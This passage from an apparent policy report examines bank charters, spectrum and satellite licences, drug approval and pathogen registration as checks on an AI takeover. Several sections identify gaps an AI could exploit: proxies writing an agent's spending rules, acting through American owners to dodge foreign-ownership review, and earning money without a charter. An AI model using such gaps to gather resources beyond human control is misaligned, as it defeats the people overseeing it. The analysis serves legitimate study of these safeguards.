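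A favourable policy can also end. On 2 October 2026 the Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association, sued the OCC, arguing that the agency has exceeded its legal powers by giving trust charters to crypto companies (Williams, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*, 2026).

### A bank for AI agents

Catena Labs, which builds financial services for AI agents, filed for a trust charter on 18 May 2026. The OCC gave conditional approval 123 days later, on 18 September, the same day as approvals for two other digital-asset firms (Lucy, *OCC OKs three digital asset firms for trust bank charters*, 2026). Catena's chief executive, Sean Neville, had earlier co-founded Circle.

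Catena Labs (2026) applied to open a bank that would hold and manage dollars, securities and digital assets, convert between them, and settle transactions. The bank would have no deposit insurance and make no loans to the public. Customers would reach it only electronically, mostly by connecting their own software to it. Its directors and officers would all be people, although when it applied, Catena had not yet found two of the five directors or a chief financial officer.

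In May the company opened its platform for AI agents to selected businesses without waiting for the charter. According to Catena's *Our Banking and Governance Platform for AI Agents is Open*, an agent can get a verified identity, open an account, hold dollars and make and receive payments by card or stablecoin. Bankless adds that each identity leads back to a responsible person or business. By August agents could pay for data, software tests or computing time directly from a dollar account, in amounts as small as a tenth of a cent.

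The customer can cap the agent's spending, limit it to approved sellers and require a person's consent for unusual payments. Catena enforces these rules in protected hardware that checks each transaction before signing it. Catena says that neither it nor the agent can move a customer's funds alone. In a demonstration in February, an agent sent $10 to a known account without a person's approval, because the customer had allowed up to $50 a day. When the agent tried to pay $8 towards a card bill, the system held the payment until a person approved it.

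This is a sensible defence against an agent that makes mistakes or that an outsider has hijacked. It offers less protection against a customer who is acting for the AI, since that customer writes the rules and gives the approvals. In that case the main safeguards would be Catena's identity checks and its record of every payment, which investigators could follow afterwards. These descriptions come mostly from Catena itself, and its service is still at an early stage.

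Catena writes in *The Regulated Foundation for Agentic Finance* that it wants a charter because technology platforms only route money, while banks hold it and stand behind it. The difference may be small for the customer's agent, which could already hold and spend dollars four months before the OCC approved anything.

### What an actor can do with money and no charter

The law requires a charter for taking deposits from the public, but people and companies can hold their own money without one. A company with an ordinary account can collect payments from customers, pay staff, rent servers, buy land and trade shares with its own funds. It can raise more by borrowing or selling shares. Catena raised $48 million from investors before it had a charter. Most of what the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario do with money would not require a charter.

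Even moving other people's money on a large scale does not require a bank charter. Wise handles billions of dollars in payments worldwide each year, and The Paypers reports that the OCC's refusal did not affect its American business because its state licences remained in force. Money transmitters do need those licences; *Exemptions, emergency powers and operating without a licence* covers operators that go without them. An actor that wants a charter's benefits sooner might buy a bank or partner with one, which *Buying a licensed company or working through one* examines.

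Deposits would be an awkward source of money for a takeover. For its first three years, Erebor must give the OCC 60 days' notice of any significant departure from its business plan and wait for the agency's agreement. It could not take in savings to fund loans and then spend the money on a computing centre without officials asking why. Companies face far fewer questions about how they use money from investors or sales.

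An actor without a charter does not control its own access to payment systems. A bank can freeze a customer's account, close it or report the customer to the authorities. In October 2026, some American banks were already limiting what AI agents could do with accounts, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). Digital assets weaken banks' control, because anyone who holds the cryptographic keys can move bitcoin without a bank's consent. But the issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze tokens, and landlords, power companies and chip suppliers mostly want payment in ordinary money. An AI without a charter would therefore need at least one bank to keep accepting it, or the people acting for it, as a customer.

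## Spectrum, satellite and network licences

Customers of communications services, like customers of financial services, need no licence, but a company needs one to transmit on its own frequencies, operate satellites, or carry the public's calls and data abroad.

Radio signals on the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other. Governments license the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry signals through the air, mainly to prevent this.

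When a phone company holds the sole right to a band in Chicago, no other company can use that band there, whereas one bank's charter doesn't stop the next applicant from getting one. The wait for spectrum therefore depends on when somebody offers the rights, as well as on how fast officials work. The formula for an approval's total time needs another term here, W, for the wait until the rights are offered, which an AI can't shorten by working faster.

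### Waiting for an auction

The FCC auctions many of the frequencies that mobile operators want most. It chooses a band, writes the rules, vets the bidders and gives the winners exclusive licences for particular areas. In 2026 it sold 200 licences in the AWS-3 band for $3.5 billion, an average of $17.5 million each. According to the FCC (2026), this was its first auction since 2022, and the spectrum had gone unused for more than a decade. Congress had let the agency's general power to hold auctions lapse in March 2023 and did not restore it until July 2025. Between the 2022 and 2026 auctions, no bidder could have bought a new licence this way, regardless of how much money it had or how quickly it could act.

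The FCC plans to hold its next large spectrum auction, for 160 megahertz of the Upper C-band, by July 2027. It expects these frequencies to carry mobile service for most Americans by 2030, but satellite companies that use the band to deliver television have to move out first. An actor that decided in December 2026 to build a network on these frequencies would wait up to seven months for the auction, then probably more than two years before it could use them across most of the country. An AI could quickly plan the network and work out its bids, but it couldn't bring either date forward.

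A company can skip the auction by buying spectrum licences from an existing holder, as SpaceX and AT&T did from EchoStar. The section *Buying a licensed company or working through one* covers this route.

### How a satellite company gets its licence

Satellite systems mostly share frequencies, so an operator can usually apply without waiting for an auction. The scarce resource is priority, the right to make other systems work around yours.

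The company files a description of its satellites, orbits and frequencies. As usual, the FCC checks that the filing is complete and gives public notice of it. If the FCC approves the plan, it sets deadlines for launching the satellites so that the company can't hold on to frequencies it doesn't use.

In July 2026 the FCC voted to replace its satellite rules with a new set, Part 100. Under the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), officials have 30 days either to publish a notice of the application or to tell the applicant what is missing. According to a law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 2)* (2026), objectors then have 15 days to file, the applicant has 10 days to respond, and the objectors have five more to reply. A complete application should therefore finish these steps within 60 days of filing.

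The FCC still has no deadline for the decision itself. If it has not acted within 60 days after public comment ends, it only has to tell the applicant why.

The larger change is that officials will presume that a system serves the public interest if it complies with the rules, an approach the FCC calls "default to yes". They will look more closely where, for example, the applicant wants a waiver, has foreign owners, or needs frequencies that federal agencies use. Even then, the FCC can approve the application conditionally, letting the company start using the frequencies that raise no problem while talks continue about the rest.

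Part 100 replaces most of the technical essays in an application with standard forms and yes-or-no certifications. This shortens preparation for every applicant, so writing quickly becomes less of an advantage. An AI would gain more by designing a system that needed no waivers. It could also have officials check its company's ownership before the design was ready. A company whose ownership has already been checked can start operating a ground station as soon as the FCC publishes notice of the application, provided it needs no waivers, avoids federal frequencies and accepts interference from others.

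Operators that want priority in the busiest satellite bands must join a processing round, a group of applications that the FCC treats as equal in standing. Under the new rules, a round opens every 1 January and closes on 31 October. Each successful applicant must post a $10 million bond within 30 days of approval. The bond falls to zero once 90% of the satellites are in place. This requirement would make it expensive for an AI to win priority for dozens of speculative systems. An operator outside the rounds needs no bond, but must accommodate existing and future systems.

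According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)*, operators in a round keep the older launch deadlines of six and nine years, while those outside follow a looser international schedule. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that an operator that misses a deadline can lose its priority. Amazon's satellite internet business was due to have 1,616 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*, reports that the FCC waived the deadline and let Amazon keep launching, but took away the system's spectrum priority until March 2028.

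### A million computers in orbit

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to one million satellites that would work as solar-powered data centres. Its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), presented the system as a way to meet surging demand for AI computing. Computers in orbit need no land, cooling water or grid connection, so they avoid many of the local disputes that delay data centres on the ground. However, the rocket launches that carry them need separate licences.

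The satellites would communicate with one another mainly by laser, which the FCC does not license. SpaceX therefore needed radio frequencies chiefly for tracking and controlling the satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX offered to use these frequencies on an unprotected, non-interference basis, meaning that it would have to avoid interfering with other users and could not complain if they interfered with it. The company also asked the FCC to exempt it from the processing round, the bond and the launch deadlines.

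| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | SpaceX files | 0 |
| 4 February | FCC accepts the application for review | 5 |
| 6 March | Objections due | 35 |
| 16 March | SpaceX answers, on the day its reply is due | 45 |
| 23 March | Objectors' final replies due | 52 |
| 25 November | FCC approves part of the plan | 299 |

Because these dates were fixed, SpaceX would have saved little or no time by answering instantly. Of the 299 days, 247 came after the final replies. SpaceX may have spent some of those days answering further questions, but the FCC was probably responsible for most of the wait. The shorter timetable in Part 100 would have cut the public exchange from 47 days to 30, saving 17 of the 299 days.

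EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC granted part of the application and deferred the rest. SpaceX may operate at altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometres, though it had asked for up to 2,000. For backup and emergency control, it may use a narrower range of frequencies than it requested, without protection from interference, as it had offered. It must also report twice a year how many satellites it has launched and removed from service, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

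The FCC kept launch deadlines for SpaceX but made them generous. SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. To finish on time, it would have to launch an average of more than 70,000 a year, starting now. It has about 11,000 in orbit today. Building and launching the satellites will probably take far longer than the ten months SpaceX waited for its licence.

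Amazon's satellite subsidiary and the satellite company Viasat objected that the plan would increase the risk of collisions and debris, and the American Astronomical Society feared it would harm observations of the night sky. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC considered effects on astronomy and the environment outside its jurisdiction. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) had listed the agency's core duties in satellite licensing as managing spectrum, preventing interference, protecting national security and limiting debris. Officials with those duties have little reason to ask how much computing power one owner should control, or what the computers will do. Carr welcomed the project as a step towards "super intelligence".

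### The slower case of Starlink

SpaceX has waited much longer for approval of its second-generation Starlink internet network. It applied on 26 May 2020, and its plan came to comprise 29,988 satellites. The FCC approved 7,500 of them in 2022 and another 7,500 on 9 January 2026, so after more than five and a half years SpaceX had permission for about half. SatNews (2026) reports that the agency put off a decision on the other 14,988.

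SpaceX caused some of the delay by changing its plan. It amended the application in August 2021 and December 2022, and in October 2024 it asked for new orbits and many more frequencies. The FCC took almost four months to publish a notice of the 2024 changes and another 11 months to rule on them.

The plan also needed far more radio spectrum than the orbital data centres did. It covered many bands, including some that federal agencies use, and SpaceX wanted to exceed the usual power limits inside the United States. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) explains that the agency chose to proceed in steps and had examined how the satellites already in orbit performed. Their performance amounts to a physical demonstration, which SpaceX could provide only by flying satellites.

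The January order also sets conditions that SpaceX must meet after approval. It has to complete talks with national-security and safety agencies before it uses many of the bands. If it causes harmful interference to a federal system, it must stop at once. If too many satellites fail in orbit, it may also have to stop launching until the FCC approves a new plan for dealing with debris.

The first second-generation Starlink satellite was working by February 2023, and SpaceX could expand the network while the rest of its application waited, so the FCC did not hold Starlink back for five years. The orbital data centres also have only partial approval, on weaker radio rights. Still, the agency has become faster. It says its backlog of satellite applications fell by 43% in 2025 and by a further 15% in the first five months of 2026, a total cut of roughly half. As with bank charters, the wait depends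 partly on how much the officials in charge want to approve.

### Coordination between countries

Satellites pass over many countries, so national licences are not enough to prevent interference. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the international register of frequencies and orbits. A company has to ask a government to file with the ITU on its behalf. The ITU publishes the filing, and governments whose systems might suffer interference negotiate with the government that filed it.

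An earlier filing generally has the stronger claim. The operator has seven years to bring the frequencies into use. A large constellation must then reach 10% of its planned size within two more years, 50% within five and 100% within seven. The FCC gave SpaceX's orbital data centres the same intervals, counted from the date of approval.

Coordination can take years, but it need not delay the first launch. The FCC let SpaceX start operating its second-generation satellites before the ITU had ruled on whether they met its power limits. Part 100 also lets companies file with the ITU through the United States before they apply for an American licence, so they can claim a place in the international queue early. Each country still decides whether a satellite company may serve customers on its territory.

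### Running a network and the review of foreign owners

A common carrier is a company that offers to carry anybody's calls or data. American law requires it to get authorisation from the FCC before it provides service between the United States and other countries. This has usually been quick, with the FCC approving routine applications 14 days after public notice. Domestic service is easier still, because the FCC has given all carriers general permission to provide it.

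Foreign ownership can make the process much longer. If a foreign investor owns 10% or more of a company, the FCC normally sends the company's international application to Team Telecom, a committee of security agencies. The committee looks for risks such as spying and sabotage, and may recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A presidential order of April 2020 gives it 120 days for a first review and another 90 if it finds the case needs closer study.

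The whole process can take longer than those 210 days, because the count starts only when the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions, and the FCC still has to make its own decision afterwards. Before 2020 the committee had no fixed deadlines, and China Mobile's American subsidiary, which applied in September 2011, was not refused until May 2019.

A separate rule limits foreign ownership of companies that hold certain radio licences, including mobile operators and broadcasters. Foreigners may not own more than 25% of such a company's American parent unless the FCC finds that this serves the public interest, according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes* (2026). The agency clarified the procedure in January 2026. Applicants must name the individual trustees behind any trust that holds a stake, and someone with a 10%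 share in an investment company can count as controlling all of its votes.

These rules could expose an AI that used a foreign company or a chain of trusts as cover. They would do less against an AI that acted through American citizens who owned the company outright, because the extra review applies to foreign ownership.

### Communications that need no licence

Most communication needs none of these approvals. Anyone with a service contract can use the internet. A mobile operator's licence covers its customers' phones, and SpaceX's licence covers Starlink subscribers in much the same way. The ordinary email accounts in Karnofsky's scenario need no permission from the FCC.

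Wi-Fi and Bluetooth work in unlicensed radio bands, which anyone can use without applying for anything. The FCC limits the power of the devices and approves each model before it goes on sale. The devices have a short range and no protection from interference, but a factory full of robots could run on such a network, with an ordinary internet connection to the outside. The FCC recently created a class of unlicensed devices in the 6 GHz band that can use more power in more places.

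Spectrum and network licences therefore mainly hinder an AI that wants to own its communications. Ownership would make it independent of providers, which can disconnect a customer and can often tell investigators who was paying. But a customer can hold accounts with several providers, and internet companies usually check new customers less closely than banks do.

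## Approval of medicines and clinical trials

A company that wants to sell a new medicine spends most of the time before approval testing it on patients, and much less waiting for officials to decide. In the United States, the company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests the drug on people and again before it sells it. It has to repeat the process for each new drug.

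### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Researchers first look for a promising molecule, test it on cells, and give it to animals to find out which doses are harmful. They don't need the FDA's permission for this. Bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years in total, according to the 2022 critique. Human trials now take about ten years, which would leave up to five for the early work.

The company then sends the FDA its animal results, a description of how it makes the substance, and a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trial may go ahead, provided an independent ethics board has approved it. Officials who think the trial would be too dangerous can order a clinical hold, which lasts until the company has dealt with their concerns.

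Most drugs go through three phases of trials.

| Phase | Who takes part | Main question | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses are safe? | Several months |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | Several months to two years |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients, sometimes many more | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment? | One to four years |

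If the results are good, the company applies to sell the medicine. The FDA aims to decide a standard application in ten months and a priority application in six. Priority applications are for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. For a new molecule, both periods start only after a 60-day check of the filing, so the company waits about 12 months for a standard decision and about eight for a priority one.

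During the review, FDA staff may also inspect the factory, and faults there can lead to a refusal even if the trials went well. In 2025 the FDA's main drug centre sent 19 refusal letters for 18 new drugs. A company can apply again once it has fixed the problems listed in the letter.

### Ten years of trials and one year of review

The best recent figures come from IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers. IQVIA (2026) put the median length of clinical development at ten years in 2025. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, gives 8.9 years for 2024. The time needed to enrol enough patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months.

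Time also passes between trials, while the company studies the results, decides whether to continue and prepares the next trial. IQVIA's research arm, the IQVIA Institute, had earlier estimated that these gaps took up 17 months of a typical programme. They grew by three months in 2025, according to the institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

These figures allow a rough estimate of the time each change would save. The table assumes that the ten years include a 12-month FDA review, that the gaps now total 20 months, and that each of three trials takes 16.3 months to enrol its patients.

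| Change | Months from first human trial to approval |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| The FDA decides in two months instead of 12 | 110 |
| No FDA review at all | 108 |
| No gaps between trials, and enrolment takes half as long | About 76 |
| No gaps, faster enrolment and no FDA review | About 64 |

Abolishing the review would make the whole process only 1.1 times as fast. If IQVIA's ten-year figure excludes the review, the process would still take ten years without it. Abolishing the 30-day check before the first trial would save even less time.

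### What an AI could speed up, and what it could not

Some of a clinical trial is office work that an AI could speed up, although the formula for an approval's total time treats the whole physical demonstration, D, as fixed. An AI could compare thousands of trial designs, search medical records for suitable patients, check data as they arrive and finish the analysis within hours of the last result. It could also prepare the next trial while the current one was running, which would remove much of the gap between them.

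Recruitment is harder to speed up, because patients have to agree to take part and clinics need staff to treat and examine them. Applied Clinical Trials blames slow enrolment partly on overworked clinics and argues that technology alone can't solve this. The executive who recommends extra staffing works for IQVIA, which sells it, but the point about clinics is still plausible.

So far, AI seems to have helped companies choose better drugs without making trials faster. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase 1, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. In Phase 2 the AI-enabled programmes did about as well as the others, and too few have finished Phase 3 to compare. The sample is small, and industry-wide success rates have not changed. Better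 candidates would mean fewer failures per approved drug, but every successful drug would still need its own trials.

Follow-up, the time until an outcome appears in patients, is the part of a trial that no AI could speed up. For example, the FDA approved Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo 50 days after filing, based on two trials in which patients took the drug for 72 weeks, according to the FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002*. Treatment in those trials lasted about ten times as long as the review.

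A company can sometimes shorten follow-up by recruiting more people. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 870 heart attacks to give a reliable answer, and 3% of participants have one each year. With N participants, the trial takes 870/(0.03 × N) years after enrolment, which is two years for 14,500 people or one year for 29,000. A rich AI could therefore shorten follow-up somewhat, but recruitment would take longer. A drug that needs three years to have any effect would still need at least three years of follow-up.

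Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. In July 2026 the FDA approved Merck's pill Lipfendra because it lowers LDL cholesterol. A trial with more than 14,500 participants is still testing whether it reduces illness and death from heart disease (Quartz, 2026). An AI might discover other early signs, but someone would have to follow patients to show that these signs predict the real outcome, and the FDA would have to accept them.

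### The national priority voucher

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company with one could expect a decision on its drug in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five aims, such as meeting a large unmet medical need, lowering costs or moving production to the United States. Companies can't transfer this voucher, but they can sell an older kind, created by Congress, that shortens the review target from ten months to six.

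The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* says that the legal standards for approval stay the same. The company sends some documents early and talks with reviewers throughout. A panel of senior officials discusses the reviewers' findings before the relevant FDA centre decides. The first seven approvals came within about two months of filing.

| Medicine | Use | Days from filing to approval |
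|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | 60 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 44 |
| Tecvayli with Darzalex | Multiple myeloma | 55 |
| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | 54 |
| Foundayo | Obesity | 50 |
| Otarmeni | Inherited deafness | 61 |
| Bizengri | Bile-duct cancer | 42 |

Some of these were easier to review than a completely new drug. The FDA had first approved Augmentin XR in 2002, and Wegovy only needed approval for a higher dose.

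The day counts also leave out some of the work. Foundayo's ordinary deadline was 20 January 2027, which suggests that Lilly submitted the application about three weeks before the FDA's count began. The FDA also asks voucher holders for manufacturing data at least 60 days before the rest of the application. If Lilly followed that schedule, officials had part of the file for more than four months, which is still much faster than a normal review.

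The FDA has refused to approve one drug in the programme, Disc Medicine's bitopertin, which is intended for a rare disease that makes people extremely sensitive to sunlight. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that the decision took four months, twice the maximum target. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, took the refusal as a sign that a voucher didn't guarantee approval.

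### Objections to the voucher

Critics first complained that nobody could tell how the FDA chose the drugs. The consumer group CSPI (2026) found no stated reason for 13 of the 22 vouchers. The agency published its selection criteria in January 2026, after it had chosen 18 drugs. Ten of the 22 vouchers went to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. This gave companies reason to think that political favour could shorten a review, though it doesn't prove that anyone traded a voucher for a lower price.

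The programme's legal basis is also uncertain. Congress wrote the FDA's older fast-track programmes into law, while this one relies on the agency's general powers to organise its work. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warns in *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that a disappointed company or a public-interest group could challenge the programme in court. It adds that moving experienced reviewers to a few favoured drugs could slow the review of all the others.

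Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said in a report carried by PBS that a review of one to two months "just does not have scientific precedent". The report also found that staff working on an anti-obesity pill had heard they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. CSPI cites research on drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, which found that those from the FDA's expedited programmes later needed 38% more safety-related label changes than other drugs. Some of those programmes also accepted different kinds of evidence, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from faster review. The voucher drugs haven't been on sale long enough to show whether faster review makes them less safe.

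### The programme after Makary

Makary resigned in May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas took over as acting commissioner. On 4 June the FDA held a public hearing on the programme, where several speakers criticised it. The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left.

On 12 November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. According to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026), Reuters relied on six sources and internal documents, and found that the panel of senior officials had stopped working. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, replied that the pilot was still running and the agency was using comments from the hearing to improve it. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 12 approvals, five of them since Makary's departure. Nine drugs still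 await a decision, and career scientists now control their timetables. The programme appears closed to new applicants.

Fast reviews have continued without the panel. Rasonque, Revolution Medicines' pill for pancreatic cancer, had a voucher but, according to Reuters, never went before the panel. The FDA accepted the application on 22 July and approved the drug 35 days later, on 26 August, according to CancerNetwork (2026). McGovern notes that this was typical for a breakthrough cancer drug under the agency's existing procedures.

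The review was short because the drug's benefit was large and the evidence was ready. The FDA reported that in a trial of 500 patients, half of those on Rasonque lived at least 13.2 months, against 6.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The company had worked on the drug's mechanism since 2014, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib, Validating RAS(ON) Tri-Complex Platform in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026).

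### Europe and China

Getting permission for a trial usually takes longer in the European Union. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, national authorities have about 60 days to decide on most trials, or up to 106 if they ask questions. In China, a company may normally begin a trial if the regulator has not objected within 60 working days, and some innovative drugs qualify for a 30-working-day route.

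Permission to sell a medicine takes a similar time in all three places. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a standard application, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, and the European Commission must then issue the licence. China's targets are 200 working days for a standard application and 130 for a priority one.

A company that chooses the fastest country could save weeks or months in a process that takes years. It can sell a medicine in one country without waiting for approval in others. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, and 30 of them went on sale only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute.

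### What the FDA does not control

The FDA's two permissions are needed only to test medicines on people and to sell them. An AI could design molecules, study how a disease works and publish its findings without applying to the FDA. It could hire contract research and manufacturing firms for the laboratory work, a route that *Buying a licensed company or working through one* examines.

The approval requirement is also a weaker barrier to income than the ten-year wait suggests, because an AI could sell the rights to a promising molecule before anyone had tested it on a person. The buyer would then have to run the trials and apply for approval. Roland reports that most of the AI-related research deals drug companies signed in 2025 concerned discovery.

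Even the ban on supplying unapproved drugs has exceptions. In May 2026, the FDA let Revolution Medicines begin supplying Rasonque to patients outside its trials, three months before approving the drug. The FDA can also authorise unapproved products in an emergency, as it did with the first Covid-19 vaccines (discussed in *Exemptions, emergency powers and operating without a licence*).

None of these rules restrict which organisms a laboratory may keep. In the United States, the most dangerous ones are restricted under a separate registration system for select agents.

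## Registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Under American law, an organisation must register before it can possess certain dangerous pathogens, even if it only stores them. This requirement matters more for preventing AI takeover than drug approval does, because somebody helping an AI obtain a biological weapon would have to possess the pathogen. Anyone who holds a listed pathogen without registration risks civil and criminal penalties, whatever their purpose, so the authorities can intervene before anyone is hurt. Pathogens also require a room, equipment and trained staff, which inspectors can visit, whereas money and software are much harder to trace.

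### Safety standards and clinical certificates

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, with precautions matched to the microbe. The Federal Select Agent Program licenses the possession of select agents. The last column of the table, taken from its 2024 annual report, shows how many organisations it had approved to work at each level. Some organisations appear in more than one row.

| Biosafety level | Typical hazard | Typical precautions | Approved organisations |
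|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Ordinary good practice | None |
| 2 | Moderate risk to staff | Restricted access, cabinets for work that may splash | 65 |
| 3 | Serious disease that can spread through the air | Controlled entry, air that flows inwards | 181 |
| 4 | Deadly disease, often with no treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air | 8 |

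Biosafety levels come from federal guidance on working safely. Funders and regulators can make the guidance compulsory, but meeting the level 3 standard does not give a laboratory the right to hold any particular organism.

Clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, need a different licence, a federal certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The certificate is meant to make test results reliable. Officials look at staff qualifications, quality checks and whether the laboratory gets the right answers on trial samples.

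The certificate does not permit a laboratory to keep select agents. A clinical laboratory that identifies one in a patient's sample must notify the Federal Select Agent Program. If it is not registered for that agent, it must then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a laboratory that is. In 2024, the programme received 1,484 reports of agents found through diagnosis and similar testing.

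### How a laboratory registers

Congress passed the law behind the programme in 2002. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which deals with threats to people, runs the programme with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which deals with threats to animals and crops. Their list includes the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox, and the toxin ricin. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held registrations. More than a third were academic institutions, and 17% were companies.

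An applicant fills in a form that describes its building, the agents it wants to hold, the work it plans, the rooms it will use and the people who will have access. It must name a responsible official, and the FBI checks everyone's records (see *The people a licence must name*). Inspectors then visit to confirm that the form is accurate and the laboratory follows the rules. The programme issues a certificate only after the applicant meets every requirement.

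A new bank can get conditional approval based on its plans, but a laboratory has to be built before inspectors can approve it. The applicant therefore has to spend most of the money before it knows whether the laboratory will be approved.

The certificate covers only the agents, places and work it lists. A laboratory has to apply for an amendment to add a room, an agent or a new line of research. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments that needed its review, and more than half of them changed the description of work it had already approved. A laboratory also needs permission to send an agent to another organisation or receive one, and officials approved 231 such transfers that year. Registrations and individual clearances normally need renewal at least every three years. *Buying a licensed company or working through one* covers what happens to a registration when the laboratory changes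 owner.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had permission to handle select agents. The programme granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals, and denied access to 18 people. Four of them appealed, and none succeeded. So few refusals could mean that the check deters unsuitable people from applying, or that it looks for only a few disqualifying facts.

Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires the occupier of a building to notify the government before keeping a listed pathogen there.

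### How long registration takes

The annual report groups new applications by the year they arrived, which gives a rough idea of the wait.

| Year of application | Under review during 2024 | Approved in 2024 | Withdrawn in 2024 | Still under review at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

One of the seven successful applicants had waited at least four years. The median applicant filed in 2023, so it waited less than two years and probably about one. The table omits applicants approved before 2024, so its older rows contain only the slow cases. It also doesn't show who caused the delay. An applicant that filed in 2019 may have spent years finishing its building.

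The Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days, or about four weeks, to write up an inspection, according to its 2025 summary, which covers 164 final reports. It issued 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. Twenty were late, 19 of them because a lapse in government funding limited the agencies' work from 1 October to 12 November.

Those 19 days are a small part of an applicant's wait. The count starts on the Monday after the inspection ends, so it leaves out the time before inspectors arrive and the time the laboratory spends correcting what they find. Most of the reports concern laboratories that were already registered. In 2024 the programme carried out 196 inspections and had only 15 new applicants under review.

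Building a laboratory can take longer than getting it registered. The US government began building its main laboratory for dangerous animal diseases, in Kansas, in 2015 and opened it in 2023. That is an extreme case, because the site is very large and operates at biosafety level 4. A modest level 3 laboratory should take much less time, especially in an existing building.

An AI could help design the laboratory and quickly write the safety manual, security plan and application form, but this would save little time overall. Suppose construction takes 24 months, paperwork three and registration 12, one after another. An AI that did the paperwork instantly would cut the total from 39 months to 36. Staff can write most of the documents during construction, so the real saving might be close to zero.

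### What a list leaves out

The programme controls only the agents on its list, and the list changes slowly, although the law requires a review every two years. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) recounts that the agency asked for comments on possible changes in March 2020. APHIS published its proposal in January 2024, and revisions to the list took effect in January 2025, almost five years after the first notice. The 2020 notice was about removing agents, so the delay probably left some laboratories under stricter control than they needed. Officials might add a new danger faster, but they would still have to recognise it first.

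The list is short partly because Congress wanted a short list. Officials must consider how harmful an agent is, how it spreads and whether treatments exist. Since 2018, APHIS has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hinder research on the disease more than the risk justifies. A much longer list would bring thousands of hospitals, universities and companies into a system with about 200 inspections a year.

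Most biology therefore does not require this licence. Researchers can study harmless bacteria, grow ordinary cell cultures, sequence genes and design proteins on a computer without registering as holders of select agents. Other rules may still apply, such as workplace safety law and import permits, but a licence for a few dozen organisms and toxins cannot broadly limit what an AI learns about biology.

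The register also depends on holders knowing what they have and reporting it. According to APHIS, the programme has received at least 100 reports since 2003 from organisations that found a select agent they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples belonged to researchers who had since left, and some had already sat unused for decades when the rules began. Officials learned of the unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, without a report from its operators, as described in *Exemptions, emergency powers and operating without a licence*.

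Registered laboratories have a good official record. In 2024 they reported no thefts and nine losses. They recovered one of the lost items, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, though it referred 14 security matters to the FBI. These figures are the programme's account of its own work, and they provide little information about anyone outside it.

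The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the structure of the American system prevents it from detecting and responding to certain classes of threat, and that its tools have not kept up with technology.

### Review by institutions and funders

Other controls cover what researchers plan to do with an organism. Universities that take NIH money for work with engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee review the work, and the government can refuse to fund a project it considers too dangerous.

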